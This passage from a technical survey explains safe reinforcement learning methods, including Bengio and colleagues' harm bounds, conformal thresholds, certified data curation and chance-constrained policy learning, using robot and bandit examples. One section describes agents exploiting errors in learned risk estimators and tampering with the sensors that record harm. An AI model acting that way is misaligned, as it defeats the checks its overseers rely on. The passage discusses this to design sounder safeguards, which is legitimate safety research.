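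Bengio and colleagues' simpler bound applies when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The robot multiplies each theory's posterior by its harm probability, which gives 0.006, 0.012, 0.04 and 0.018. The cracked-plank theory has the highest product, so the robot uses that theory's harm probability, 0.5, as its estimate. If the true theory has a prior above zero, then after enough data an estimate chosen this way is at least the true harm probability. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is needed, so the robot can't tell whether it has enough.

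Independence is unrealistic for a learning agent, because its earlier observations affect what it does and sees next. The other bound does not assume independence. The agent lists the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory only if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the sum of its own posterior and those of all theories above it. The last column of the table shows each theory's posterior as a share of this sum. The bound is the highest harm probability among the theories that remain.

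With $\alpha=0.1$, only the dry and damp planks remain, so the bound is 0.04. With $\alpha=0.05$, the cracked plank also remains and the bound rises to 0.5. If $\alpha$ is 0.02 or less, all four remain and the bound is 0.9. At $\alpha=0.1$, the robot would cross a bridge that simple averaging would lead it to refuse, because it has discarded the theories that account for most of the risk. The rule is therefore more cautious than averaging only if $\alpha$ is small enough.

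To get a guarantee that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, the designer must choose

$$\alpha<\delta\,P(i^*),$$

where $P(i^*)$ is the prior of the true theory. The proof uses the fact that a true theory is unlikely ever to look very implausible. The inverse of its posterior never rises on average, whatever the agent does. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. The total posterior is at most 1, so a theory with that much posterior always meets the condition for staying on the list. The bound can't be below the true harm probability while the true theory is on the list.

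If the robot's four theories had equal priors of 0.25, a 95% guarantee would require $\alpha$ below 0.0125, and the bound would then be 0.9. The reassuring bound of 0.04 at $\alpha=0.1$ has a guarantee of less than 60%, and the bound of 0.5 at $\alpha=0.05$ has a guarantee of less than 80%. With more theories, each prior would be smaller, so $\alpha$ would have to be smaller too.

Bengio and colleagues also give a weaker bound that is easier to compute. It equals the highest product of posterior and harm probability, divided by $\delta P(i^*)$. For the bridge with $\delta=0.05$, this is $0.04/0.0125=3.2$, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

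### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten features, each equal to 0 or 1, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features counted toward the reward. An arm's reward was the number of those features equal to 1, plus random noise. If the reward went above a set level, the machine exploded and the run ended, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous. The agent had up to 25 steps and started by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely.

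Bengio and colleagues tested a guardrail that removed every arm whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a threshold, and ended the run if no arm was left. They compared several ways to estimate that chance, using 10,000 runs for each setting.

| Estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| True probability of an explosion | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at a threshold of 0.1 |
| Average over the posterior | No explosions at low thresholds, many at higher ones, and usually less reward than with the true probability |
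| Pessimistic theory, $\alpha$ near 1 | Few arms removed and many explosions |
| Pessimistic theory, intermediate $\alpha$ | Similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Pessimistic theory, $\alpha$ near 0 | Nearly all arms removed, few explosions and little reward |
| Theory with the highest product | Similar to $\alpha$ near 0 |

Even with the true probability, a threshold of 0.1 led to many explosions because it applied to each step separately. A risk of 0.1 at each of 25 steps gives an overall risk of 0.93.

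The pessimistic rule had no clear advantage over the average at intermediate values of $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was large, its estimates were at or above the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer arms. The rule usually underestimated the danger for arms with a true risk of 0.5, which shows that a bound can hold often overall but still fail in the cases where it matters most.

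The agent in this experiment could calculate the exact posterior over all theories. This is much harder for a realistic model of the world, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to do it and how to avoid excessive caution. They suggest training neural networks to approximate the posterior and find pessimistic theories, but these approximations would introduce new errors.

### Thresholds from held-out data

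Conformal methods leave the critic as it is and choose the threshold using data that played no part in its training. They are distribution-free, meaning that they don't assume a particular shape for the errors. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Collect $n$ new cases in which the agent carried out a proposed action, and record the critic's estimate and whether a violation followed.
2. For each possible threshold $\theta$, count the cases $k(\theta)$ in which the estimate was at or below $\theta$ and a violation followed.
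3. Add one more imaginary violation, to allow for the next case being as bad as possible.
4. Choose the highest threshold for which the resulting rate is at most the target $\tau$:

$$\frac{k(\theta)+1}{n+1}\le\tau.$$

With 200 held-out cases and a target of 0.05, the threshold may let through at most 9 violations. The probability that the action in the next case passes and causes a violation is then at most 0.05, averaged over the random draw of the 200 cases. The guarantee holds however poor the critic is, though a poor critic will force a low threshold. It requires the next case to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and it works because raising the threshold can never reduce the number of violations let through.

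The target covers all cases, including those in which the agent rejects the action. If 20% of proposed actions pass, and 4.5% of all proposed actions both pass and cause a violation, then 22.5% of the actions that pass cause one. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which an average guarantee holds although one kind of decision has a high risk. Suppose a robot takes the detour 90% of the time with a risk of 0.01, and the bridge 10% of the time with a risk of 0.4. Its average risk is 0.049, which meets a target of 0.05 despite the high risk on the bridge.

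Zhu and colleagues' method gives a separate guarantee for each action, covering the cases where the agent chooses it. It worked better for individual actions than earlier conformal methods on two real datasets, including one in medical diagnosis. It needs a finite list of actions, and it can make the agent more likely to choose a safe default in borderline cases.

A designer may also want assurance about the particular threshold chosen, instead of an average over possible sets of held-out data. Learn-then-Test provides this by treating "this threshold is too risky" as a hypothesis and testing the thresholds in a fixed order, usually starting with the strictest. It stops at the first one it can't show to be safe enough and keeps the last one that passed. It can choose an unsafe threshold only if it wrongly passes the first unsafe one in the order. Each test makes that mistake with probability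 at most $\delta$, so the probability of choosing an unsafe threshold is also at most $\delta$.

The agent gives up some reward for this stronger assurance. With 200 cases, a target of 0.05 and $\delta=0.1$, a threshold passes only if it allows at most 5 violations, compared with 9 under the averaged guarantee.

### Choosing a policy from a safe policy's data

In a 2026 method, Prinster and colleagues apply the conformal idea to whole policies. The agent has a policy $\pi_0$ whose risk is known to be acceptable and a more ambitious policy $\pi$ that nobody has tested. It combines them into

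$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\propto\min\{\pi(a\mid s),\;\beta\,\pi_0(a\mid s)\}.$$

The combined policy is the safe policy when $\beta$ is small and the ambitious policy when $\beta$ is large. Suppose the delivery robot's safe policy takes the bridge, the path and the detour with probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, and its ambitious policy takes them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With $\beta=2$, the combined probabilities are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25.

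| Policy | Average return | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4.75 | 0.019 |
| Combined, $\beta=2$ | 7.00 | 0.048 |
| Combined, $\beta=3$ | 7.33 | 0.053 |
| Ambitious | 8.80 | 0.079 |

With a limit of 0.05, the robot could use $\beta=2$ but not $\beta=3$. It doesn't know the risks in the last column, so it estimates them from runs of the safe policy. The combined policy with $\beta=2$ takes the bridge five times as often as the safe policy, so each recorded bridge crossing gets a weight of 5. The procedure adds a worst-case outcome for the next action, raises $\beta$ from its lowest value, and stops before the weighted risk first exceeds the limit.

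The guarantee covers the policy that the procedure selects, so it accounts for the selection effect. The average loss can exceed the limit by at most an amount that depends on how much the chosen $\beta$ would change if one data point were replaced. The proof requires exact weights, which are too slow to compute, so the experiments used approximate ones.

In one experiment, a language model proposed sequences in a simulated protein design task where some sequences were infeasible. Without the method, more than 80% of its proposals became infeasible. The method kept this rate under control, and moderate limits slightly improved the final results, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. In another experiment, a program chose which data to learn from under a violation limit of 0.2. It met the limit on all three datasets and in some cases predicted better than the unrestricted program.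 A third experiment filtered false claims out of medical answers.

In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) replace the average guarantee with one that holds with high probability. They estimate the likely size of the largest underestimate among the candidates and add that margin to every candidate's estimated risk. If no candidate is then within the limit, the agent falls back on a known safe policy.

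For the 20 actions at the start of this section, a 95% margin would be 0.049 if it covered the error for a single action and 0.084 if it covered the largest of 20 independent underestimates. The larger margin exceeds the threshold of 0.05, so the agent would have to reject every action, which is the right decision here. If the standard deviation of the errors fell from 0.03 to 0.01, the larger margin would be 0.028, and the agent could accept an action with an estimate of 0.022 or less.

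Real errors are rarely independent, so Guo and colleagues estimate the margin from the data. They multiply each data point's contribution to the estimates by a random number, record the largest resulting error across the candidates, and repeat this many times. The guarantee becomes exact only as the amount of data approaches infinity. Of the methods compared, theirs had the lowest risk on simulated tasks in breast cancer diagnosis, investment and question answering. On another task with medical answers, both their method and Learn-then-Test kept the risk within the limit, but Learn-then-Test was much more cautious.

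All of these tests involved single decisions or repeated choices of the same kind. Guo and colleagues list safe exploration in reinforcement learning as future work, so evidence is still limited for robots whose actions have consequences many steps later.

### Certified Safety Curation

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) uses Learn-then-Test for robots that learn from recorded runs. A neural network learns to score states from pairs of short clips, each pair labeled with which clip is safer. It then scores every recorded run, and the method keeps the runs whose scores pass a threshold. Setting the threshold requires only 200 randomly chosen runs, each labeled by whether it went over its cost limit. Finally, a policy learns to imitate the selected runs.

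With the settings used in the main tests, the method has at most a 0.1 probability of certifying a selection with more than 25% unsafe runs. If no threshold passes, it returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

The resulting policies kept their average cost within the limit on 12 of 15 simulated tasks, but the method certified its selection on only four, so most of these successes came without a certificate. Imitating only the runs known to be safe also succeeded on 12 tasks, but needed a label for every run. Haroon and Fleming estimate that an individual run of the method's policies still went over the limit with probability 0.224 across all 15 tasks, compared with 0.627 for policies that imitated every recorded run.

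The certificate applies to the training data, and a policy trained on good data can still be unsafe. On a task with a simulated swimming robot, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, but the policy that imitated them had an average cost of 59 against a limit of 20. A stronger learning method broke the limit on two of the four certified tasks when trained on all the data, but stayed within it in all 36 training runs that used certified selections.

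Refusals to certify a task proved useful as information. Haroon and Fleming also tried keeping only the more rewarding half of each selection. This was safe on the four certified tasks, but on an uncertified task with a hopping robot, it raised the average cost to 82, against a limit of 20.

Haroon and Fleming repeated the certification 2,000 times per setting with fresh labels, and at most 7.8% of draws in any setting produced a false certificate. That percentage counts all draws, including those in which the method refused to certify. For one simulated robot, the method issued a certificate in under 1% of draws, and every one of those certificates was wrong. A designer should therefore check how often the method would certify a given dataset before trusting a certificate. Haroon and Fleming give a formula for estimating this from the same 200 labels.

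### When conditions change

Suppose a robot learns to cross bridges in summer and then has to work in winter. A conservative critic raises its risk estimates for unusual actions, but only in states that appear in its data. If the data include no ice, training does not ensure that the critic will overestimate the risk of an icy plank. The critic can learn from new violations, but only after the robot has fallen.

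Basic conformal thresholds and Learn-then-Test also lose their guarantees when conditions change, and the agent itself can cause the change by updating its policy. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a threshold set under one policy is not directly valid for the next, because the new policy visits different states. It limits how far the policy change can shift the errors and adds that amount to the threshold's margin.

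Prinster and colleagues' weights correct for changes in the agent's policy, since the agent knows how often each policy would take each action, but not for changes in the environment, such as ice. If the distributions for the old and new conditions are both known, a designer can also weight held-out cases by how much more likely they are in the new conditions. But *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that large weights may require more data. For example, if ten summer runs on wet planks have to represent a whole winter, one fall among them could determine the result.

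Another option is to adjust the threshold while the robot works. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, compare the safety score predicted for each action with the score after the next observation. They use recent errors to set a margin, and a backup policy takes over if the predicted score minus the margin is too low. The margin depends on an error allowance, which changes after every step:

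$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the new score was below the predicted range and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, an error lowers the allowance by 0.04, which widens the margin, and a correct prediction raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one prediction in five is wrong. Over a long run, the error rate therefore approaches 0.2 even if conditions change.

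Huriot and colleagues tested this on a simulated car with random changes to its steering. The car took 1.7 unsafe steps per run, compared with 4.8 with a fixed threshold. In a harder driving task with 1,000 steps per run, the results depended on the target error rate.

| Method | Unsafe steps per run | Goals reached per run |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.16 |
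| Adaptive, target error rate 0.5 | 54 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, target error rate 0.1 | 20 | 0.80 |

Using any filter caused most of the drop in goals reached, and making the threshold adaptive added relatively little to it. But both the guarantee and the counts of unsafe steps rely on the learned safety score, so the method detects no error if the score is too high by the same amount before and after an action. The car could then hit an obstacle while its measured error rate stayed on target.

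### When the true theory is missing

Bengio and colleagues' bound that doesn't assume independence can handle changing conditions, provided one of the theories predicts the change. If every theory assumes that planks are equally slippery all year, summer data cannot make any of them predict ice. The robot may become very confident in the theory that best fits the summer data, and even the highest risk estimate from the theories left on its list may be far too low for January.

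If the data are independent but none of the theories is true, the posterior settles on the theories that best predict observations overall, which may not be the ones that best predict harm. A theory could predict millions of ordinary steps very well and still be wrong about the one step that causes harm. Adding more theories makes this error less likely, but it also lowers each theory's prior probability, so keeping an equally strong guarantee requires a smaller $\alpha$, which makes the agent more cautious.

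Conformal methods have no list of theories, so they avoid this problem, but they depend on the held-out data containing the right cases. If 200 runs contain no violation, the true violation rate could still be about 1.5%, and the missing violations may all be of one kind that occurs only in rare conditions. A conservative critic has the same problem with dangers absent from its training data, and its overestimates depend on how unusual an action is, regardless of the consequences.

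### When the agent exploits the estimator

An agent that trains against a risk estimator can improve its score by taking high-reward actions whose risk is underestimated, so training encourages it to exploit the estimator's mistakes. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) describes the same danger for agents trained inside a learned model, where they may find behaviour that works well in the model but badly in reality. It calls a model safe if the model never ranks one policy above another that is better in reality. This standard is demanding because it applies to every policy the agent might find.

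Conservative critics partly protect against underestimated risk. Their training raises the risk estimates for actions the current policy favours, so if the policy shifts towards an action whose risk is underestimated, that estimate starts to rise. However, training alternates between the policy and the critic, so the agent can violate a constraint before the estimate has risen enough to prevent it.

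If the true theory is on the list, Bengio and colleagues' bound is at least as high as the true risk of every action, so searching through a million actions cannot turn up one whose risk it underestimates. This solves the selection effect in principle. However, the protection depends on calculating the bound exactly, and a neural network that approximates it would have errors of its own. Bengio and colleagues leave several problems open, including how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in such a network.

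An agent could also tamper with the records of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when a sensor reports it. The data can't distinguish the two while the sensor works, so both stay on the list if $\alpha$ is small enough. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the agent will avoid disabling the sensor even once. Averaging could give that theory too little weight to affect the agent's choice.

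Prinster and colleagues' method limits exploitation in a different way, by restricting how far the agent can move from the safe policy. In the delivery example with $\beta=2$, the combined policy can take any action at most five times as often as the safe policy does. If the safe policy would take a dangerous action once in a million steps, the combined policy could take it at most five times in a million, however attractive it looked. The restriction also rules out good strategies that the safe policy almost never tries.

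Held-out data from ordinary behaviour can miss a planner's exploitation of errors in its reward model. Bakshi and Bose found that their reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons didn't predict how well the planner would do, because the planner looked for plans unlike those in the comparisons. They measured the model's errors on 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own proposals, and made the planner search less hard when the errors were large. This was the safest correction they tested and kept 86% to 94% of the imitating policy's return on two robot tasks, but it was too cautious where harder search would have helped. The error measurement also can't detect a bias that the model shares with the person who ranks the pairs.

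Zhong and colleagues' robot ranks candidate actions by learned estimates, then removes any that break fixed rules about its joints, shape and stopping distance, however well they score. An agent that exploited errors in the estimates could therefore get a worse permitted action, but never a forbidden one. In simulation, the system failed to predict 21% of collisions without the learned estimates and 14% with them. But the fixed rules can't account for a blind spot in the sensors or a load that the robot has no data on.

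## How can the total risk of a long run be limited?

Suppose a robot takes 25 steps, each with an independent violation probability of 0.04. Every step is below a risk threshold of 0.05, but the chance of at least one violation is $1-0.96^{25}$, or 64%. To keep the risk of the whole run at 5%, the risk of each step could be only about 0.002.

Limiting the risk over the next few steps doesn't sufficiently limit the total risk of a long run either. If the risk is 1% per step, any five steps in a row have a combined risk of 4.9%. A threshold of 5% on the next five steps would therefore let the robot continue every time, and its risk over 25 steps would be 22%.

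A threshold on the safety critic's estimate avoids this build-up if the estimate is exact, undiscounted and based on the policy the robot will follow. The run's violation probability is then an average of the critic's values for the possible first actions, as in the proof of SQRL's safety theorem, so it can't exceed 0.05 if none of those values does. Later risks don't add to it because the critic's values already include them. For the robot that takes 25 steps with a risk of 0.04 each, the critic would estimate 0.64 before the first step, and the mask would reject the action.

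The condition about the policy is easy to break. Suppose the robot has a 5% risk limit and can choose at each of the 25 steps between a risky step, with a violation probability of 0.04, and a safe step with none. A critic that assumes only safe steps will follow estimates the risk at 0.04 every time, so the robot may take 25 risky steps, which bring the total risk to 64%. Jansen and colleagues' shield makes this kind of assumption. The robot could take one risky step and stay within the limit, but it would need a clock or a counter to track whether it had already done so.

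A threshold at every step can also be stricter than a limit on the whole run's risk. A policy with a total risk of 0.04 might have a 10% chance of leading the robot to a spot where the remaining risk is 0.4. A limit of 0.05 on the whole run would allow this policy, but a threshold of 0.05 at each step would block the robot if it reached that spot.

### The union bound

A simple way to limit the risk of a run is to divide the allowance among its steps. Let $E_t$ be the event that the agent violates the constraint at step $t$. For two steps,

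$$\Pr(E_1\cup E_2)=\Pr(E_1)+\Pr(E_2)-\Pr(E_1\cap E_2)\le\Pr(E_1)+\Pr(E_2).$$

Adding the other steps one at a time gives the union bound, also called Boole's inequality:

$$\Pr\Big(\bigcup_{t=1}^{n}E_t\Big)\le\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Pr(E_t).$$

By the union bound, keeping the risk of each step below $\delta/n$ keeps the risk of a run of $n$ steps below $\delta$, whether or not the steps are independent. With 25 steps and a limit of 5%, the limit for each step is 0.2%. If the steps are independent and each has a risk of 0.2%, the true risk of the run is 4.9%, which is close to the 5% limit.

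The bound is overly conservative when violations come in clusters. Suppose a robot strays from its lane in 5% of runs and then stays outside for 10 of the 25 steps. The probability of a violation during a run is 0.05, but the per-step probabilities add up to 0.5. A designer who kept that sum below 0.05 would let the robot stray in fewer than 0.5% of runs, which is ten times stricter than the intended limit of 5%.

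Splitting the allowance equally can waste some of it too. If 20 of the steps are easy and need only 0.0005 each, they use 0.01 of the 0.05, which leaves 0.008 for each of the five difficult steps. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) note in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* that iterative methods for allocating risk can reduce the waste.

Despite the waste, many methods limit the sum because it is an expected cost, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) proposed replacing a limit on the whole run with this kind of limit in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*. The safety guarantee still holds for tasks that end, and up to a chosen time for tasks that continue. The replacement also allows training with standard policy gradients.

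How much reward does the replacement cost? Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, derived a bound. They limit the average share of unsafe steps in a run to $\delta/n$, which is the same as limiting the sum to $\delta$. If a policy violates the constraint in at most a fraction $\delta$ of its runs, its average share of unsafe steps can't exceed $\delta$, because each violating run contributes at most 1. The best reward under the run limit therefore lies between the best reward with a share limit of $\delta/n$ and the best reward with a share limit of $\delta$. The loss is at most

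$$\lambda\,\delta\left(1-\frac1n\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier for the stricter limit, or the rate at which reward rises as that limit is relaxed.

The bound is tight when the constraint is easy to satisfy, since $\lambda$ is then small. But $\lambda$ can be large because it is the penalty per unit of the share of unsafe steps. In a run of 25 steps, one more unsafe step raises the share by 1/25, so a penalty of 60 per unsafe step means $\lambda=1500$. With $\delta=0.05$, the bound on the loss is 72, which is far more than the delivery robot could earn on any route.

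### Counting only the first violation

The union bound becomes exact if it counts only the first violation of each run. A run has at most one first violation, so first violations at different steps can't overlap, and their probabilities add up to the probability that the run has any violation. In the lane example, only the first of the ten steps outside the lane counts, so the sum is 0.05.

Counting in this way requires a record of whether a violation has already happened, so Cordiano and colleagues add two indicators to the state. The first indicator is 1 until a violation occurs and 0 afterwards, and the second is 1 only at the moment of the first violation. The expected total of the second indicator equals the violation probability, so the limit on the run becomes an ordinary expected-cost constraint that is no stricter than the original limit. Because they discount the running costs but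 not the risk, the best action can depend on the time, so they also add the current discount factor to the state.

The same method works for runs that never end. With a constant risk per step, a violation is certain sooner or later, so the probability of a first violation has to shrink fast enough for the sum to stay within the limit. If it is 0.025 at the first step and halves at every step after that, the total is 0.05. Controllers for endless runs usually rely on disturbances having a fixed maximum size. Cordiano and colleagues show that the total risk can be small even without such a maximum, if the controller steers the system towards a safe point and the disturbances fade as it gets there.

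### Why is a limit on total cost harder?

When the constraint applies to a total cost, an indicator for the first violation isn't enough, because whether a cost of 1 at step 20 takes the run over its limit depends on the earlier costs. An expected cost is simpler, because a cost of 1 adds the same amount to it whatever happened before.

Suppose a robot has to cross two rivers. At each one, it can wade through a ford, which causes one unit of water damage, or take a ferry, which causes none. A run violates the constraint if the total damage exceeds 1.

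| Policy | Average damage | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, then ferry | 1 | 0 |
| Ferry, then ford | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at each river | 1 | 0.25 |
| Toss one coin at the start to choose between the first two plans | 1 | 0 |

The robot that tosses a coin at each river has action probabilities halfway between those of the first two policies. Both of those policies satisfy a chance constraint with $\delta=0.05$, but the halfway policy doesn't. A set is convex if it contains every point on the line between any two of its members, so the set of acceptable policies isn't convex here. This makes optimisation harder, because a search that moves gradually from one acceptable policy to another may have to pass through unacceptable ones.

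The last two policies in the table use the ford equally often at each river. The linear program for expected costs represents a policy only by how often the agent takes each action in each state, so it can't distinguish these two policies, although their violation probabilities are 0.25 and 0.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Now suppose wading damages the robot only 20% of the time. Wading across a river gives a return of 3, and taking the ferry gives a return of 1. The damage limit is still 1, so a run violates it only if the robot is damaged at both rivers. At most 1% of runs may violate the limit.

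A robot that ignores its own damage can use the first ford every time and the second ford one time in four. Its violation probability is $0.2\times0.25\times0.2=0.01$ and its average return is 4.5. It could do better if its state included the remaining budget $b$, which starts at 1 and falls by 1 whenever the robot suffers damage. A violation occurs when $b$ becomes negative. The robot can then work out the risk backwards:

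1. At the second river with $b=1$, the ford has no risk, because damage would only use up the budget.
2. At the second river with $b=0$, the ford has a risk of 0.2.
3. At the first river, the risk of using the ford is 0.8 times the robot's risk at the second river with $b=1$, plus 0.2 times its risk there with $b=0$.

| Policy | Average return | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, then ferry | 4.0 | 0 |
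| Ford, then ford one time in four | 4.5 | 0.01 |
| Ford, then ford only if undamaged | 5.6 | 0 |
| Ford, then ford if undamaged, or one time in four if damaged | 5.7 | 0.01 |
| Ford both times | 6.0 | 0.04 |

Knowing the remaining budget raises the robot's best possible return under the 1% limit from 4.5 to 5.7, because the robot can take risks when it has budget to spare and be careful otherwise. Randomising adds only 0.1, by using whatever part of the 1% allowance the best deterministic policy leaves unused.

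Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*, tested the value of this knowledge in a ten-step problem with a cost limit of 15. Their policy can depend on how its cost so far compares with the usual cost of reaching the same state. When the limit applied to the average cost of all runs, the best return was 15.00 with or without this information. When it applied to the average cost of the worst half of runs, the information raised the best return from 12.07 to 14.40, and when it applied to the worst tenth, from 9.40 to 13.93. These limits are on the CVaR rather than the violation probability, but the agent benefits for the same reason.

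Randomising can matter more than it does in the river example. In an example from *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, the agent has to stay safe with probability at least 0.25. One action has zero cost and always causes a violation. The other has a cost of 1 and is safe half the time. Always choosing the second action gives a safety probability of 0.5 at an average cost of 1. Choosing between the two by a fair coin toss gives a safety probability of exactly 0.25 at an average cost of 0.5, and every other policy that meets the requirement has a higher average cost. The coin toss is also an example of the deliberate failure that the paper criticises, since half the time the agent chooses a certain violation to reduce its average cost.

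### Bellman distributional certificates

In September 2026, Lu and Yi published a way to compute an upper bound on a policy's violation probability when the transition probabilities are unknown. They call this bound a Bellman distributional certificate, after the Bellman equation, the general name for step-by-step recursions like the one for the safety critic.

Their runs never end and their costs are discounted, so the remaining budget could take infinitely many values. They make the problem finite in three steps:

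1. They cut the run off after $H$ steps, late enough that all later discounted costs add up to no more than a small allowance, and subtract the allowance from the cost limit.
2. They divide the rest of the limit into small equal units and round the number of units down.
3. They charge each step's discounted cost in the same units, rounded up.

In one experiment, the cost limit is 0.30, the allowance is 0.005, each unit is 0.0015 and the discount factor is 0.85. This gives 48 steps and a budget of 196 units. A cost of 0.1 uses 67 units at the start of the run but only 14 units ten steps later, because of the discount.

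Rounding always makes the test stricter, so a run that stays within the rounded budget also stays within the true limit. But a policy whose costs often end up just under the limit may fail the rounded test even though it satisfies the real constraint.

The violation probability then follows a recursion over the state $s$, the remaining budget $b$ and the time $h$:

$$q(s,b,h)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;q(s',\,b-w,\,h+1).$$

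Here $a$ is the policy's action and $w$ is the rounded charge for it. At time $H$, $q$ is 1 if the budget has run out and 0 otherwise. The calculation for the two rivers is a small case of this recursion.

To deal with the unknown probabilities $P$, Lu and Yi assume access to a simulator that can draw $n$ next states for every pair of state and action. They compute the observed frequencies $\hat P$ for each pair, and treat a distribution $p$ as plausible if

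$$\text{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,p)\le\frac{(d_0-1)\ln(n+1)+\ln(SA/\zeta)}{n}.$$

The left side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly $p$ fits the observed frequencies. On the right, $d_0$ is the largest number of next states that any action can lead to, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\zeta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. At every step of the recursion, the method replaces $P$ with the plausible distribution that gives the highest violation probability. This distribution can include next states that never appeared in the samples.

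Suppose a designer has tried a ford 1,000 times and the robot was damaged 200 times. With four state-action pairs, two possible outcomes and $\zeta=0.05$, the highest plausible damage probability is 0.264. The certificate for using both fords is therefore $0.264^2$, or about 0.07, while the direct estimate is 0.04. If at most 5% of runs were allowed to end in a violation, the designer would have to reject this policy for now. If the damage rate stayed the same, about 8,100 trials would bring the certificate below 0.05.

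The certificates also account for the selection effect that arises when an agent searches among policies that look safe. All policies share the same sets of plausible distributions. With probability at least $1-\zeta$, every set contains the true distribution. In that case, every certificate is at least as high as its policy's true violation probability, even if the agent chose the policy after seeing the data. Testing each policy separately would need a correction for the number of policies, which can grow exponentially with the number of states.

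### How many samples, and how much computation?

Lu and Yi prove that their method needs a total number of samples of about

$$\frac{SA}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\rho^2}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall in return, and $\rho$ is a safety margin. The method guarantees a return close to that of the best policy whose rounded violation probability is at most $\delta-\rho$. Halving $\varepsilon$ or $\rho$ makes its term four times larger.

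They also prove that no method that learns deterministic policies from such samples can do much better in the worst case. The part of the formula that depends on $\varepsilon$ is the same as for reinforcement learning without constraints, so although chance constraints are hard to compute with, learning with them doesn't necessarily take much more data.

The method has to find the policy with the highest estimated return among all those with an acceptable certificate. Lu and Yi assume a planner that can do this, but don't provide one. They prove that exact planning is NP-hard even when the transitions are known and involve no chance, so there is probably no method that is fast for every large problem. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. At each step the agent takes or leaves one item, with the item's value as the reward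 and its weight as the cost, so a planner that always found the best policy would also solve every knapsack problem.

Lu and Yi avoid the difficulty in their experiments by using few enough policies to check one by one. In one experiment, an agent charges and discharges a battery in a simulated power grid with 14 nodes. The discounted total of line overloads may exceed 0.30 in at most 15% of runs. The problem has 880 state-action pairs and 145 policies, and they ran 60 trials for each number of samples.

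| Samples per pair | Trials that returned a policy | Trials that found the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 59 | 0 |
| 3,750 | 60 | 8 |
| 4,000 | 60 | 52 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 60 |

All 599 policies the method returned during the experiment satisfied the constraint. Finding the best one reliably took 4.4 million samples, which is easy in a simulator but not on a real power grid.

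Lu and Yi compared this chance constraint with a limit on the average cost. By Markov's inequality, an average of at most $0.15\times0.30=0.045$ guarantees that no more than 15% of runs exceed 0.30. The method with the average-cost limit returned no policy with 10,000 or fewer samples per pair. Even with perfect knowledge, it would reach a return of 4.455, compared with 4.464 for the best policy under the chance constraint.

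That difference is only 0.2%, so the chance constraint's main advantage on the grid was needing fewer samples. It made a larger difference in an artificial problem where the agent chose between a safe and a risky action in each of eight states. The certificates led to an average return of 4.40 there, compared with 3.91 for the average-cost limit, although this took 8 million samples per pair.

### Policy gradients for violation probabilities

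When there are too many policies to check one by one, an agent can adjust its policy gradually. To do this, it needs the gradient of the violation probability, which measures how that probability changes with the policy's parameters $\theta$. According to *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), earlier methods replaced the constraint with a bound or approximated its gradient. The paper gives an explicit formula for the gradient and uses it to train a policy for a navigation task.

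Lu and Yi derive a similar formula for their rounded budgets. The probability of a run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on $\theta$. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, q=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf 1\{\text{violation}\}\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,b_t,t)\Big].$$

The agent can estimate this from its own runs without knowing the transition probabilities. When it uses the estimate to reduce its risk, every run with a violation makes all the actions in that run less likely.

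Such estimates are noisy. If a robot makes one fatal mistake in a run of 500 steps, the update penalizes all 500 actions equally. If only 5% of runs have a violation, the other 95% contribute nothing to the sum. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain therefore developed an actor-critic version, which trains a critic alongside the policy, and proved that its gradient estimates vary less. Their guarantee that the policy is safe and nearly optimal holds only on average over training, so the final policy could still be unsafe.

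Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the noise by judging shorter stretches of the run. At each step, the agent receives a bonus if the most recent steps, up to a chosen window length, were all safe. A one-step window rewards every safe step, as a limit on the sum would, while a window as long as the run rewards only a completely safe run. The bonus grows when too few complete runs are safe and shrinks when more are safe than necessary.

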